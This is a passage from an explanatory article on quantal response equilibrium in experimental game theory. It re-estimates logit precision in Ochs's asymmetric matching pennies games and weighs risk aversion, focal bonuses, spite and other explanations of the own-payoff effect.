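- Multiply the number of times people chose each action by the logarithm of its probability, and add up the results. The total is the log-likelihood. It is negative, and closer to zero means a better fit.
- Do the same for other precisions, and keep the one with the highest total.

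Take rounds 1 to 16 of Ochs's game with X at 4. Eight players in each role planned ten plays per round, which makes 1,280 plays per role. Row players chose Up about 675 times and Down 605 times, and Column players chose Left about 468 times and Right 812 times. With p for the probability of Up and q for the probability of Left, the log-likelihood is

675 ln(p) + 605 ln(1 − p) + 468 ln(q) + 812 ln(1 − q).

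McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs into 1982 US cents, so precision here is per cent. Row's prize for Up and Column's prize for either win were both worth 1.11 cents, and Row's prize for Down was worth 0.28. Solving the game at several precisions gives:

| Precision | Up | Left | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −1774 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | −1765 |
| 1 | 59% | 45% | −1755 |
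| 1.5 | 61% | 41% | −1749 |
| 1.85 | 62% | 38% | −1748 |
| 3 | 62% | 31% | −1755 |
| 5 | 60% | 26% | −1776 |
| Infinity | 50% | 20% | −1822 |

The best-fitting precision is 1.85, as McKelvey and Palfrey reported. Turocy reproduced this estimate with Gambit, a software package for game theory, but got a log-likelihood of −2796 instead of the original −1747 and could not explain the gap. The gap disappears if each role made 1,280 plays instead of the 2,048 Turocy assumed. Turocy multiplied sixteen rounds by 128 pairs of players, but 128 is probably the number of decisions per role (eight players in sixteen rounds), with each decision covering ten plays. The mistake doesn't affect the estimate of precision, because multiplying all the counts by the same number doesn't change which precision fits best.

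Gambit starts from random play at zero precision and follows the curve of equilibria in small steps, so it doesn't need a table like the one above. At each step it computes the curve's direction, moves a little in that direction, and then corrects the new point so that it satisfies the equilibrium equations. It can check the log-likelihood along the way with almost no extra computation. In a game with several branches of equilibria, this search covers only the principal branch, so a better fit might lie on another branch.

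### How close the fits were

McKelvey and Palfrey divided the 52 rounds into four blocks and estimated a separate precision for each:

| Rounds | Precision | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.85 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | Infinity | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% |

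The model fits the third block almost exactly. In the first block, its prediction for Up is nine percentage points too high, and a forecast of 50% would have been closer for that role.

The log-likelihoods put the errors for both roles on one scale. The second column below shows the highest value that any model could reach with one fixed probability for each action, which it would do by matching the observed frequencies exactly:

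| Rounds | Best possible | Logit QRE | Random play | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | −1726 | −1748 | −1774 | −1822 |
| 17–32 | −1731 | −1735 | −1774 | −1870 |
| 33–48 | −1640 | −1640 | −1774 | −1709 |
| 49–52 | −412 | −420 | −444 | −420 |

In the first 32 rounds, Nash equilibrium fits worse than coin tossing because it predicts Left too rarely. Logit QRE can never fit worse than either, since its curve includes both, coin tossing at zero precision and Nash equilibrium at infinite precision. In the first three blocks, it fits a good deal better than both.

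These numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. In rounds 1 to 16, a difference of 27 between logit QRE and random play means that the data are several hundred billion times more probable under the model. This calculation treats all 1,280 plays as independent, but each player decided on ten at a time. If each set of ten counted as a single observation, the difference would be 2.7, and the data would be only about 15 times more probable.

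### Did precision rise with experience?

Precision rose overall, but not steadily. It was slightly lower in the second block than in the first, about twice as high in the third, and infinite in the last.

Column's choices account for nearly all of this. Between precisions of 1.5 and 3.3, the model's prediction for Up stays at 61% or 62%, while its prediction for Left falls from 41% to 30%. So the estimate rises when Column players choose Left less often, and it hardly depends on what Row players choose. This is why the fitted frequency of Up stayed flat over the first three blocks, even though Row players chose Up more often.

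I don't think the small dip in the second block means much. Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays in each role, with a true precision of 1.5, and estimated precision from each sample. The estimates averaged 1.50, but individual estimates ranged from zero to 5.2, and a quarter were below 1.05. Ochs's blocks contain more plays than that, but from only eight people per role.

Players were still making mistakes in the last block, even though the estimated precision was infinite. Row players chose Up 45.5% of the time, so Left won more often than Right, and a Column player with infinite precision would have chosen Left every time. Column players chose it only 28.5% of the time. The estimate was infinite because Row players choose Up at least half the time in every logit QRE of this game, so none could match the data, and the nearest point on the curve was Nash equilibrium.

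### What a cent does to the fit

Converting points to cents matters because a point was worth more to Column than to Row. A precision of 1.85 for each cent is about 0.5 per point for Row and 2.1 per point for Column. In the model, Column players therefore respond strongly to any excess of Up, which keeps Up at or below 62%. Up peaks at 73% when both roles have the same precision per point.

That makes a large difference in rounds 1 to 16. If both roles had the same precision per point, the best estimate would be about 0.1, with a log-likelihood of −1771, hardly better than tossing a coin. The conversion uses the rates at which Ochs actually paid the two roles. But the good fit depends on assuming that people are equally sensitive to a cent in either role, which the logit formula doesn't require.

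Comparing experiments raises the same problem. McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted older zero-sum games. In one, published by Barry O'Neill in 1987, each player had four actions. In Nash equilibrium both choose a particular action 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel published a similar game with five actions in 1992. Turocy gives the 1995 estimates as about 1.3 for O'Neill's game and 0.25 for Rapoport and Boebel's version with payoffs of 10 and −6, again per 1982 cent. The table sets them beside the first three blocks of Ochs's game. The stake is the difference between winning and losing, taken for Ochs's game from Column's side:

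| Experiment | Precision per cent | Stake in cents | Precision × stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 4 | 1.6 to 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| O'Neill | 1.3 | 9.1 | 12 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 0.25 | 11.4 | 2.9 |

Ochs's players look the most careful when precision is measured for each cent of payoff, but O'Neill's were the most careful by a wide margin relative to what they could win or lose. At a precision of 1.3, the logit equilibrium of O'Neill's game is close to Nash equilibrium, with one player choosing the special action 36% of the time and the other 43%. Both the precision and the precision multiplied by the stake differ across the three experiments, so an estimate from one would have been a poor guess for another.

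### A shortcut that leaves out the game

Solving for an equilibrium at every precision is slow in large games, so researchers often use a shortcut that Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu introduced for auctions in 2005. If people are playing a QRE, their beliefs are correct on average, and the observed frequencies of their actions are good estimates of the equilibrium probabilities. A researcher can therefore use those frequencies to calculate each action's expected payoff, hold those payoffs fixed, and find the precision at which logit responses to them best fit the data.

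In rounds 1 to 16, Up was worth 0.408 cents and Down 0.177 cents against the actual Column players. Left was worth 0.527 cents and Right 0.587 cents against the actual Row players. The single precision that best fits responses to these values is 1.01, well below the 1.85 from the full method. With a precision of 1.01, the fitted frequencies are 56% for Up and 49% for Left.

These fitted frequencies aren't an equilibrium. If Column really played Left 49% of the time, Up would be worth 0.54 cents to Row, but the calculation still values it at 0.408. Each role responds to fixed values, as if the other side were not a strategic player, which is the mistake Tsebelis complained about. Bland and Turocy describe the result as a collection of separate decision problems, one for each player. Fitted separately, the two roles give very different estimates of precision. Row's 52.7% implies a precision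 of about 0.5, because Row players barely favoured Up although it was much better than Down. Column's 36.6% implies about 9, because Column players strongly favoured Right for a tiny advantage. The estimate of 1.01 is a compromise between the two.

Bland and Turocy compared the two methods on all four blocks:

| Rounds | Precision, following the curve | Precision, observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
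| 1–16 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | Infinity | 0 |

(Their first figure differs from Turocy's 1.85 in the second decimal place.) The two methods agree completely when play is exactly at a logit QRE, and they nearly agree in the middle blocks, where play was close to one. From the same data in the last block, one method estimates Nash equilibrium and the other estimates coin tossing.

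Bland and Turocy prove a result that explains the zero estimate. If the shortcut's estimate is above zero, the fitted choices earn the same total across both roles as the observed choices, holding the value of each action fixed. Higher precision always raises the fitted total, so the estimate can be above zero only if players earned more than they would have by tossing a coin against the same opponents. In rounds 49 to 52 they earned less, 0.79 cents per play for the two roles together instead of 0.82, because they chose each of the better actions, Up and Left, less than half the time.

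This can happen however close play is to Nash equilibrium. Suppose players mixed in the Nash proportions. In about half of all large samples, Row players would by chance choose Up slightly less than 50% of the time. Left would then be slightly better than Right, but Column players would still choose Right about 80% of the time, so they would earn slightly less than if they chose each option half the time. Researchers using the shortcut would conclude that everyone was choosing at random. Because of this error, they should not use it on games with mixed equilibria unless the full calculation is infeasible.

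The shortcut can also produce false differences between experimental treatments. Bland and Turocy simulated auctions in which each of two bidders knows what an object is worth to them but not to the other, and the higher bidder pays their own bid. One version had slightly higher values than the other, and the true precision was 16 in both. Following the curve gave median estimates of 16.1 for low values and 16.2 for high values. The shortcut gave 12.9 and 15.0, so an experimenter who used it might well report that bidders were less careful when values were low.

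Turocy tried to check whether the shortcut also underestimates precision in the two zero-sum games. For O'Neill's game, however, the code simulates Ochs's game again, so it doesn't test O'Neill's game. The auction simulations are better evidence that the problem extends beyond matching pennies, and Bland and Turocy show that in other games the shortcut can overestimate precision.

It is less clear how often researchers need the shortcut. In 2016 Turocy put the practical limit for the full method at about 100 actions in total. Bland and Turocy argue that the full method can handle larger games than many researchers have assumed, if they follow the curve instead of solving from scratch at each level of precision.

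### How much the free parameter explains

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, attribute the attention the model has received partly to how well it has fitted laboratory data. Such fits are less impressive when researchers choose a parameter afresh for each data set. McKelvey and Palfrey used four values of the precision parameter to fit eight frequencies in Ochs's game, while Nash equilibrium had no parameters to adjust.

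In this case, though, a single precision gives about 86% of the improvement over random play that four separate precisions give. The log-likelihood is −5574 with a precision of 2 for all 52 rounds and −5543 with four precisions, compared with −5767 for random play and −5821 for Nash equilibrium.

That number might not carry over to other games, though, even if the players never change. The usual estimate gives everyone the same precision. Suppose that half of a group chooses at random, with a precision of zero, and the other half has a precision of 4. A researcher who sees only the group's average choices, and fits one precision to them, gets a different answer depending on how much better one action is:

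| Advantage of the better action | Share choosing it | Fitted precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 |

When the advantage is large, the careful half almost always chooses correctly, while the careless half is still right only half the time. The average can't rise above 75%, so the fitted precision has to fall. It would look as though people had become less careful when more was at stake, although nobody had changed. *Homogeneity Bias*, an analysis of fitting one logit parameter to people who differ, therefore warns against expecting the estimates to agree across games. It recommends that anyone who wants to predict new games with a single "representative" player estimate that player from data that cover the full range of payoffs.

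## Why does the fitted model exaggerate the effect of own payoffs?

In repeated matching pennies, a fitted logit QRE usually predicts that Row will choose Up more often than people do. Beggs (2021), in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*, fitted a single precision parameter to two of Ochs's games. The model predicts Up 65% of the time when X is 9 and 62% when X is 4, but Row players chose it 59.5% and 54.2% of the time over the whole experiment. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* gives a higher estimate of 63% for the first game, which is still below the model's 65%.

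### Four games at Caltech

Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber designed an experiment, published in 2000, to test what the model predicts when payoffs get larger. They ran eight sessions with twelve Caltech students in each. Every group played two of the four games below, for 50 rounds each, with randomly drawn opponents. The prizes are in cents, and all other payoffs are zero:

| Game | Row's prize, Up and Left | Row's prize, Down and Right | Column's prize for a mismatch |
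|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| C | 360 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Games A, B and C have the same Nash equilibrium as Ochs's game with X at 9, and game D has the same equilibrium as his game with X at 4. In equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time in all four games, and Column plays Left 10% of the time in A, B and C and 20% of the time in D.

In a logit QRE the size of the prizes matters too, since quadrupling them works like quadrupling precision. Going from A to B makes Column react more sharply to any excess of Up, which should push Up back towards one half. The fitted figures here are from Beggs, with one precision for all four games:

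| Game | Up, observed | Up, logit QRE | Left, observed | Left, logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.3% | 72.3% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| B | 63.0% | 56.0% | 24.4% | 10.5% |
| C | 59.4% | 56.2% | 25.7% | 10.1% |
| D | 55.0% | 63.9% | 32.8% | 22.6% |

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's own fit to game A gives 69.0% for Up and 11.5% for Left, which is closer for Up but no better for Left. The model predicts too much Up in the two games with small prizes for Column, too little Up in the other two, and far too little Left in all four.

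Comparing games A and D shows the own-payoff effect. Cutting Row's big prize from 90 cents to 40 lowered the frequency of Up from 64% to 55%. Only two groups played game D, though, and Goeree and colleagues report that they chose Up 46% and 64% of the time. Both groups chose Up more often in game A, so the direction is consistent, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Larger payoffs changed choices much less than the fitted model predicts. At the fitted precision, quadrupling Column's prizes should have lowered the frequency of Up by 16 percentage points, but it fell by about one. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested four predictions about payoff size and found statistically significant support for none of them.

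### Where the money is large, choices are less accurate

The cause of the misfit is easier to see from what each action was worth against the actual opponents. In game A, Up earned Row players 21.7 cents on average (0.241 × 90) and Down earned 7.6, an advantage of 14.1 cents. The same calculation for both roles in every game gives:

| Game | Row's advantage from Up | Row chose Up | Column's advantage from Right | Column chose Right |
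|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.1 cents | 64% | 2.9 cents | 76% |
| B | 14.4 cents | 63% | 10.4 cents | 76% |
| C | 62.8 cents | 59% | 7.5 cents | 74% |
| D | 6.4 cents | 55% | 1.0 cent | 67% |

In every game, row players had more to gain from the better action than column players did, yet chose it less often. Column players in game D chose Right two thirds of the time, though it earned them only one cent more. In game C, row players gave up 63 cents each time they chose Down, which they did in 41% of rounds. No response function can produce this pattern if it is the same for both roles and makes an action more likely when its advantage is larger.

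It also explains why changing the precision doesn't help. In game A, if Row plays Up 64% of the time in a logit QRE, then Column plays Left either about 11% of the time, at high precision, or about 49%, at very low precision. People chose Left 24% of the time.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber compared the logit model with a cruder benchmark, the noisy Nash model, the same mixture of Nash play and coin tosses that failed to explain Row's choices in Ochs's game. With 35% coin tosses in game A, it matches the frequency of Left exactly and puts Up at 50%. The noisy Nash model rules out own-payoff effects, yet it fitted better than logit QRE in every game but B, because matching the frequency of Left improved the fit more than predicting the direction in which Up departs from 50%.

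The noisy Nash model lost that lead when McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber let precision differ across subjects. A mixed group can be insensitive to payoff size, because quadrupling the stakes hardly affects people who already choose correctly almost every time or people who ignore payoffs. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that a single precision fitted to such a group is always lower than the group's average. The shortfall grows with the stakes, as in the earlier example of the group in which half the people chose at random.

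Differences between people don't remove the problem in game A, however. Each person's chance of choosing the better action rises with its advantage, so the group's average rises too. Row players chose the better action 64% of the time when its advantage was 14 cents, while Column players chose it 76% of the time when its advantage was 3 cents. The model can fit both rates only if the Row players as a group were much less precise than the Column players, and it gives no reason to expect that from students who came from the same pool.

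*Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) also lets each player choose a precision, with higher precision taking more effort. This would explain why precision changes from game to game, but if a given precision takes the same effort in both roles, the player with the larger advantage should still make fewer mistakes. An explanation of these data has to make Up less attractive to Row than its money value suggests, or make Right more attractive to Column.

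### Risk aversion shrinks the big prize

Goeree and colleagues did the former by assuming that players dislike risk. A payoff of x is worth x^(1 − r) to them, where r is zero for a risk-neutral player. At r = 0.43, a prize of 90 cents is worth only 3.5 times as much as one of 10 cents.

If winning 10 cents counts as one unit, Up's advantage in game A shrinks to 0.241 × 3.5 − 0.759, or about 0.08 units. Right's advantage for Column is 0.286 units, because Column's only prize is 10 cents. Row now has a weaker incentive than Column, as the choices suggest, and the same reversal occurs in the other three games.

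The change also corrects the prediction for Left. Row is now indifferent when Column plays Left 1/(3.5 + 1) = 22% of the time, not 10%. In game D, the indifference point moves from 20% to 31%, and people chose Left 33% of the time.

Risk aversion without noise would therefore describe Column's choices quite well. As in Ochs's games, however, it would still predict that Row plays Up exactly 50% of the time, because Column has only one possible prize. Noise lets Row's choices respond to Row's own payoffs, and risk aversion keeps that response from being too large.

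Combining the two gives a much better fit. Beggs repeated the estimates, with one precision and one r for Ochs's two games and another pair for the Caltech games:

| Game | Up, observed | Up, QRE with risk aversion | Left, observed | Left, QRE with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 9 | 59.5% | 58.5% | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| Ochs, X = 4 | 54.2% | 55.6% | 33.6% | 33.4% |
| A | 64.3% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
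| B | 63.0% | 57.4% | 24.4% | 24.2% |
| C | 59.4% | 57.8% | 25.7% | 23.2% |
| D | 55.0% | 59.1% | 32.8% | 34.6% |

For the four Caltech games, the log-likelihood improves from −6288 without risk aversion to −5927 with it, and a perfect fit would reach −5911. (Beggs points out that the article by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, as published in 2003, reports −5899, which is impossible. Their working paper has −5929.)

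An extra parameter nearly always improves a fit, so the more interesting result is that r hardly changes between data sets. Goeree and colleagues estimate 0.42 for Ochs's data, 0.43 for the Caltech games, and 0.44 for a game of their own. They also cite estimates of 0.52 from laboratory auctions and 0.56 from timber sales. If the estimates had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, it would have been hard to see r as more than a correction factor.

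They argue that risk aversion also explains why payoff size had so little effect. When r is 0.43, multiplying all prizes by four multiplies their value by only 2.2, so higher stakes reduce the noise in choices less than a risk-neutral model implies. Their example is the step from B to C, where only Row's prizes grow. But in Beggs's estimates, the risk-neutral model already predicts almost no change in Up for this step, from 56.0% to 56.2%. The model clearly failed on the step from A to B, where it predicted a fall of 16 points and the observed fall was one point. Adding risk aversion reduces the predicted fall to 7 points, which is still far too large. Friedman (2019) reports that a model with noise in people's beliefs, but not in their responses, agrees better with the observed effects of payoff size.

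Precision, unlike r, is not stable. Goeree and colleagues' estimates of the error parameter range from 0.010 to 0.150, which they attribute to differences in payoff scales, subject pools and procedures. Those differences can't be the whole reason, because Beggs finds that the parameters also fail a test of constancy across the four Caltech games, which had the same subject pool and procedures.

### A game with a safe choice

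Goeree and colleagues also designed a game in which noise and risk aversion predict opposite things. Each player has a safe action, which pays 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, which pays 10 or 370:

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

The only Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral players has Up and Right each at 53%. Adding noise barely changes this, and it can never bring Right below one half. The proof takes four steps:

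- Up is worth 320 × (probability of Right) − 170 cents more to Row than Down is.
- Suppose Column plays Right less than half the time. That difference is then negative, so Row plays Up less than half the time.
- Right is worth 170 − 320 × (probability of Up) cents more to Column than Left is. With Up below one half, this is positive.
- Column must then play Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

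The argument uses nothing about the logit formula. It holds whenever risk-neutral players choose the better of two actions at least half the time.

Sixty-eight people at the University of Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College played the game for ten rounds in six sessions. Column players chose Right 35% of the time, and Row players chose Up 47% of the time. Against those Row players, Right paid about 20 cents more on average than Left, so Column players mostly chose the action that paid less. Left was the majority choice in all six sessions, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each session were equally likely to go either way.

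Risk aversion makes Left attractive to Column because Left removes the chance of getting 10 cents. Goeree and colleagues prove that in the logit model, more risk aversion always lowers the probability of Right. It could raise or lower the probability of Up, because Row also prefers safety but gains more from the risky action when Column plays Left more often.

The best evidence comes from a separate task with no opponent. The same subjects made ten choices between a safe lottery that paid 200 or 160 cents and a risky lottery that paid 370 or 10. The chance of the higher amount was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. A risk-neutral person would take the safe lottery four times, but these subjects took it 5.4 times on average. The corresponding estimate of r is 0.31. Goeree and colleagues then used the r and the error parameter from the lotteries to predict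 the equilibrium of the game, without adjusting either to the game, and the prediction was close to what people had done.

These subjects were not unusually risk averse either. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, also used a list of lottery choices and found that most people were risk averse at ordinary laboratory payoffs of several dollars, while few were risk loving.

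### Is it really an aversion to risk?

The 0.42 from Ochs's games is odd because his lottery-ticket payments were meant to make r zero. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the payments failed to do so. It is also possible that r partly measures something else that makes people undervalue a big prize. If so, its agreement with the lottery and auction estimates would be partly luck.

One possible explanation is that people misjudge probabilities. In experiments on individual decisions, people typically give small probabilities too much weight. Goeree and colleagues replaced risk aversion with a weighting function that allows small probabilities to be either overweighted or underweighted. It fitted Ochs's data about as well, with a log-likelihood of −2075 against −2072 for risk aversion. But the estimated parameter is 1.32, where values below 1 would mean that people overweight small probabilities,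 and at 1.32 they treat a 10% chance as if it were about 5%. This improves the fit because someone who underestimates the chance of Left will undervalue Up, but it contradicts the evidence that made the explanation plausible. The estimated risk-aversion parameter, in contrast, matched the lottery choices.

Beggs suggests that people dislike only the uncertainty that comes from the other player. In this model, a player who mixes 60–40 between Up and Down first works out what that mixture earns on average against Left and what it earns against Right. The player then prefers mixtures for which those two averages are not too far apart. Mixing works as insurance, so people have a reason to mix even when one action is better on average, and Row puts more weight on Up as its prize grows. Nobody makes mistakes in this model, and it has a single parameter, ε, for the dislike of uncertainty. The ratio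 of Up to Down in Ochs's game is

X^(ε(1 − ε)/(1 + ε²)).

At the estimate of 0.41 for the Caltech data, this gives a 61% probability of Up in games A, B and C. The formula depends only on the ratio of the prizes, so multiplying a player's payoffs by four has no effect, which is close to what McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found. The model fits their data better than QRE with risk aversion (−5918 against −5927) and has one fewer parameter. Also, ε passes the constancy test that precision fails.

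It does worse in twelve games by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, where a player's payoff depends less on chance in the opponent's choice. Ordinary QRE fits those games better. Adding risk aversion to QRE there gives an r of only 0.16, so r is less constant than the first three estimates suggest, although one would expect a poor estimate from games with little risk to avoid.

The logit formula may itself contribute to the exaggeration. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had people play 200 matching pennies games each, with one prize for each player varying between 10 and 48 units. With that many games, they could estimate how players value payoffs and how the errors are distributed without assuming the form of either. The errors were clearly not logit. Very small and very large errors were more common than the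 formula implies, and medium-sized ones were rarer. When they assumed logit errors, they strongly rejected the hypothesis that players value money in proportion to its amount. When they let the errors take any shape, that hypothesis did about as well as a curved utility function.

Some of the apparent risk aversion in matching pennies may therefore come from assuming the wrong distribution of errors. If very large errors are more common than the model assumes, people will sometimes miss even a large advantage, which limits the own-payoff effect much as a less valuable prize would. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) similarly found that allowing for risk aversion made little difference to how many subjects departed from quantal response. However, its games had only moderate differences in payoffs, and it warns that risk could matter more in other games.

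Risk aversion explains two results that a different error shape can't. If both roles make the same kinds of errors, a different error shape doesn't explain why Row players at Caltech were less accurate than Column players who had less at stake. It also doesn't explain the result in the game with the safe choice, because the proof there covers any errors that leave the better action at least as likely as the worse one.

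### A bonus for actions that stand out

In Goeree and Holt's one-shot games, the logit model instead understates the effect of own payoffs. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* fits a common precision to the versions with prizes of 320 and 44 cents. The model predicts that 79% will choose Up in the 320 game and 35% in the 44 game, but 96% and 8% did. Risk aversion would make the fit worse, since people in the 320 game acted as if they valued the big prize more than in proportion to its size. A logit QRE can match that game only if people are risk-seeking, and no attitude to risk within standard expected utility theory makes it fit the 44 game.

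The focal model adds a fixed bonus to the expected payoff of any action that stands out, and then applies the logit formula as usual. Up stands out in the 320 game and Down in the 44 game. With a common bonus, the predictions are:

| Prize | Up, observed | Up, logit QRE | Up, focal model | Left, observed | Left, focal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 96% | 79% | 95% | 16% | 18% |
| 44 | 8% | 35% | 7.5% | 80% | 81% |

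The improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameter. The score on the Akaike criterion, which penalizes a model for each parameter, falls from 89.3 to 73.4 (lower is better). Giving each game its own bonus raises the score to 75.4.

But the estimated bonus is about 55 cents. Up was worth only 11 cents more than Down to the Row players in the 320 game, so most of their preference for Up in the model comes from the bonus, not from expected payoffs. At the estimated precision, a player who expected to earn the same from both actions would choose the focal one 91% of the time.

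The focal model uses a rule to decide which actions get a bonus, because a bonus that researchers could attach to any action after seeing the data would explain very little. The rule is based on regret, meaning how much a player could wish afterwards to have chosen differently. An action is focal if the largest regret it could cause is no greater than the average across the player's actions. In games with two actions each, this picks the action that would earn more against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, or both actions if they would earn the same. The rule correctly singles out no action in the symmetric game, where ordinary QRE already does well.

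The rule also makes actions focal in other kinds of games. In a game by Andrew Schotter and colleagues, Row can take a certain 4 or a gamble between 0 and 6. The certain payoff is focal under the rule, and 57% of players took it although the gamble was worth 4.8 on average. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, Column has four actions, and about two thirds of people chose the one that belongs to no Nash equilibrium. That action is focal under the rule, but so is a second action, which people chose less often than one that is not focal.

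The same rule makes the fit worse in repeated matching pennies. Up is the focal action whenever X is above 1, so a bonus for Up would raise its predicted frequency, which the fitted model already puts too high in Ochs's games and in games A and D. To match both players' frequencies in game A, the bonus for Up would have to be about minus 13 cents. The focal model describes how a big prize attracts people who see a game once, and something must weaken that attraction when they play many rounds.

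### Spite, altruism and the students in Beijing

Players may also care about what the other person gets. In one version of QRE, each player's payoff is their own money minus α times the other player's money. A positive α means spite and a negative one means altruism. Spite could help explain the puzzle in the Caltech games by giving Column another reason to play Right, which stops Row from winning the big prize.

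*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* uses this version to interpret an experiment at Tsinghua University in June 2012. Students played Goeree and Holt's asymmetric games for 50 rounds each, with the payoffs rescaled so that the large prize was 32 units instead of 320 cents:

| Large or small prize | Up, observed | Up, Nash | Left, observed | Left, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
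| 32 | 53% | 50% | 27% | 12.5% |
| 4.4 | 40% | 50% | 72% | 91% |

When the prize was 32, Row's frequency of Up did not differ significantly from one half. When the prize was 4.4, Row players chose Down more often than Up, and the difference was modest but statistically significant. The own-payoff effect was therefore weaker in the game with the greater asymmetry, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Some Row players preferred the action with the larger prize in the first round, but this preference largely disappeared within two rounds.

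As the study says, Row players' choice frequencies were close to equilibrium. But equilibrium also requires Up and Down to be worth the same, and here Up was worth 11.4 units on average and Down only 6.9, because Column players chose Left more than twice as often as Nash equilibrium predicts. Row players could have earned over a fifth more by always choosing Up. Column players chose Right 73% of the time, though it was worth only about a quarter of a unit more than Left. This is the Caltech pattern in a more extreme form, so these results are at least as hard to explain with the ordinary logit model as the American ones.

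The risk aversion estimated from the American games isn't enough either. With r at 0.43, Row would be indifferent when Column played Left 18% of the time, and would still clearly prefer Up at 27%. For Row to be indifferent at 27%, r would have to be about 1.1.

Spite can explain the figures only if it differs between the games. Fitting the model requires an α of 0.2 for the small-prize game and 1.2 for the large-prize game, although each student played both games in the same role. At 1.2, people would give up one unit of their own payoff to reduce their partner's by one. The study suggests that larger possible payoffs bring out more spite. The same model fits Goeree and Holt's American subjects only if they were altruistic. So far, α has differed in size between the games and in sign between the countries, and no separate measurement of how these people felt about their partners supports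 the fitted values.

The study also offers a cultural explanation as a hypothesis for further work. In other experiments, Chinese subjects were quicker than Americans to take another person's point of view, and Row has to think about Column's incentives to see why going Up too often is a mistake. The subjects also differed in their training. All of the Tsinghua students had heard of game theory and 32% had taken a course in it, while McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber recruited people with little or no training. Row players who had taken a course stayed somewhat closer to the Nash frequencies, though the evidence for this is weak.

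When other students at Tsinghua played against the same partner throughout, Row players chose Up, the action with the large prize, significantly less than half the time. In a quantal response model, the better of two actions is always chosen more than half the time, so a repair that only makes Up less attractive cannot explain this result if Up still has the higher value to Row. The spite model can explain it, because a Column player who wants to deny Row the prize will keep choosing Right even when Row seldom chooses Up. Researchers could test for spite directly by measuring how much money the same people would give up to lower a stranger's earnings, just as Goeree and colleagues used lotteries to measure attitudes to risk.

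## Can any data contradict quantal response equilibrium?

QRE allows many different distributions of shocks, and Haile and colleagues proved that this lets it fit any choice frequencies that give every action a positive probability, in any game with finitely many players and actions. For any such frequencies, some set of shocks with a mean of zero makes them a QRE. This remains true if the shocks to different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. Requiring both conditions rules out some frequencies.

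### How a shock can make the worse action popular

Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with one person choosing between an action worth 1 and an action worth 2. Suppose the better action never receives a shock, while the worse one receives one of these:

- +2, with probability 0.9
- −18, with probability 0.1

The error's mean is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, as the model requires. But nine times out of ten the worse action seems to be worth 3, so the person chooses it. If we replace 0.9 with any other probability p, and −18 with −2p/(1 − p), the person chooses the worse action with probability p.

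Shocks with identical distributions can do the same if they are correlated. Suppose the better action's shock is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. The worse action's shock is always 2 higher, except that if this would put it above 10, 20 is subtracted. Both shocks are then uniformly distributed from −10 to 10, but the worse action's shock is 2 higher in 90% of cases, so the person again chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

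Extending this to games takes one more step. Given everybody's choice frequencies, one can compute what each action is worth and then pick shocks that produce those same frequencies. Suppose that in Ochs's game with X at 9, Row played Up 10% of the time and Column played Left 90% of the time. Up would be worth 8.1 and Down 0.1, so Row would be throwing away 8 points in nine rounds out of ten. A shock to Down of +9 with probability 0.9 and −81 with probability 0.1 produces exactly this behaviour. For Column, a shock to Right of +1 with probability 0.1 and −1/9 with probability 0.9 produces Left 90% of the time. Each player is responding to what the other really does, so this is a QRE. (The definition asks for smooth distributions, but narrow bell curves around these values work just as well.)

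A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for QRE in general. Haile and colleagues don't regard this as a criticism of the idea itself, and they note that every application they knew of had used independent, identically distributed shocks, usually with the logit formula. The logit equilibria of a game form a curve, and most possible outcomes lie off it, but the curve is more restrictive in some games than in others. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted in 1995, each player has three actions, and a little noise makes one of them unattractive. The logit curve then allows almost any split between the other two, as long as players choose the Nash action at least as often as the other one. Haile and colleagues recommend working out the range of outcomes a model allows in a particular game before drawing conclusions from its fit.

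### What the axioms rule out

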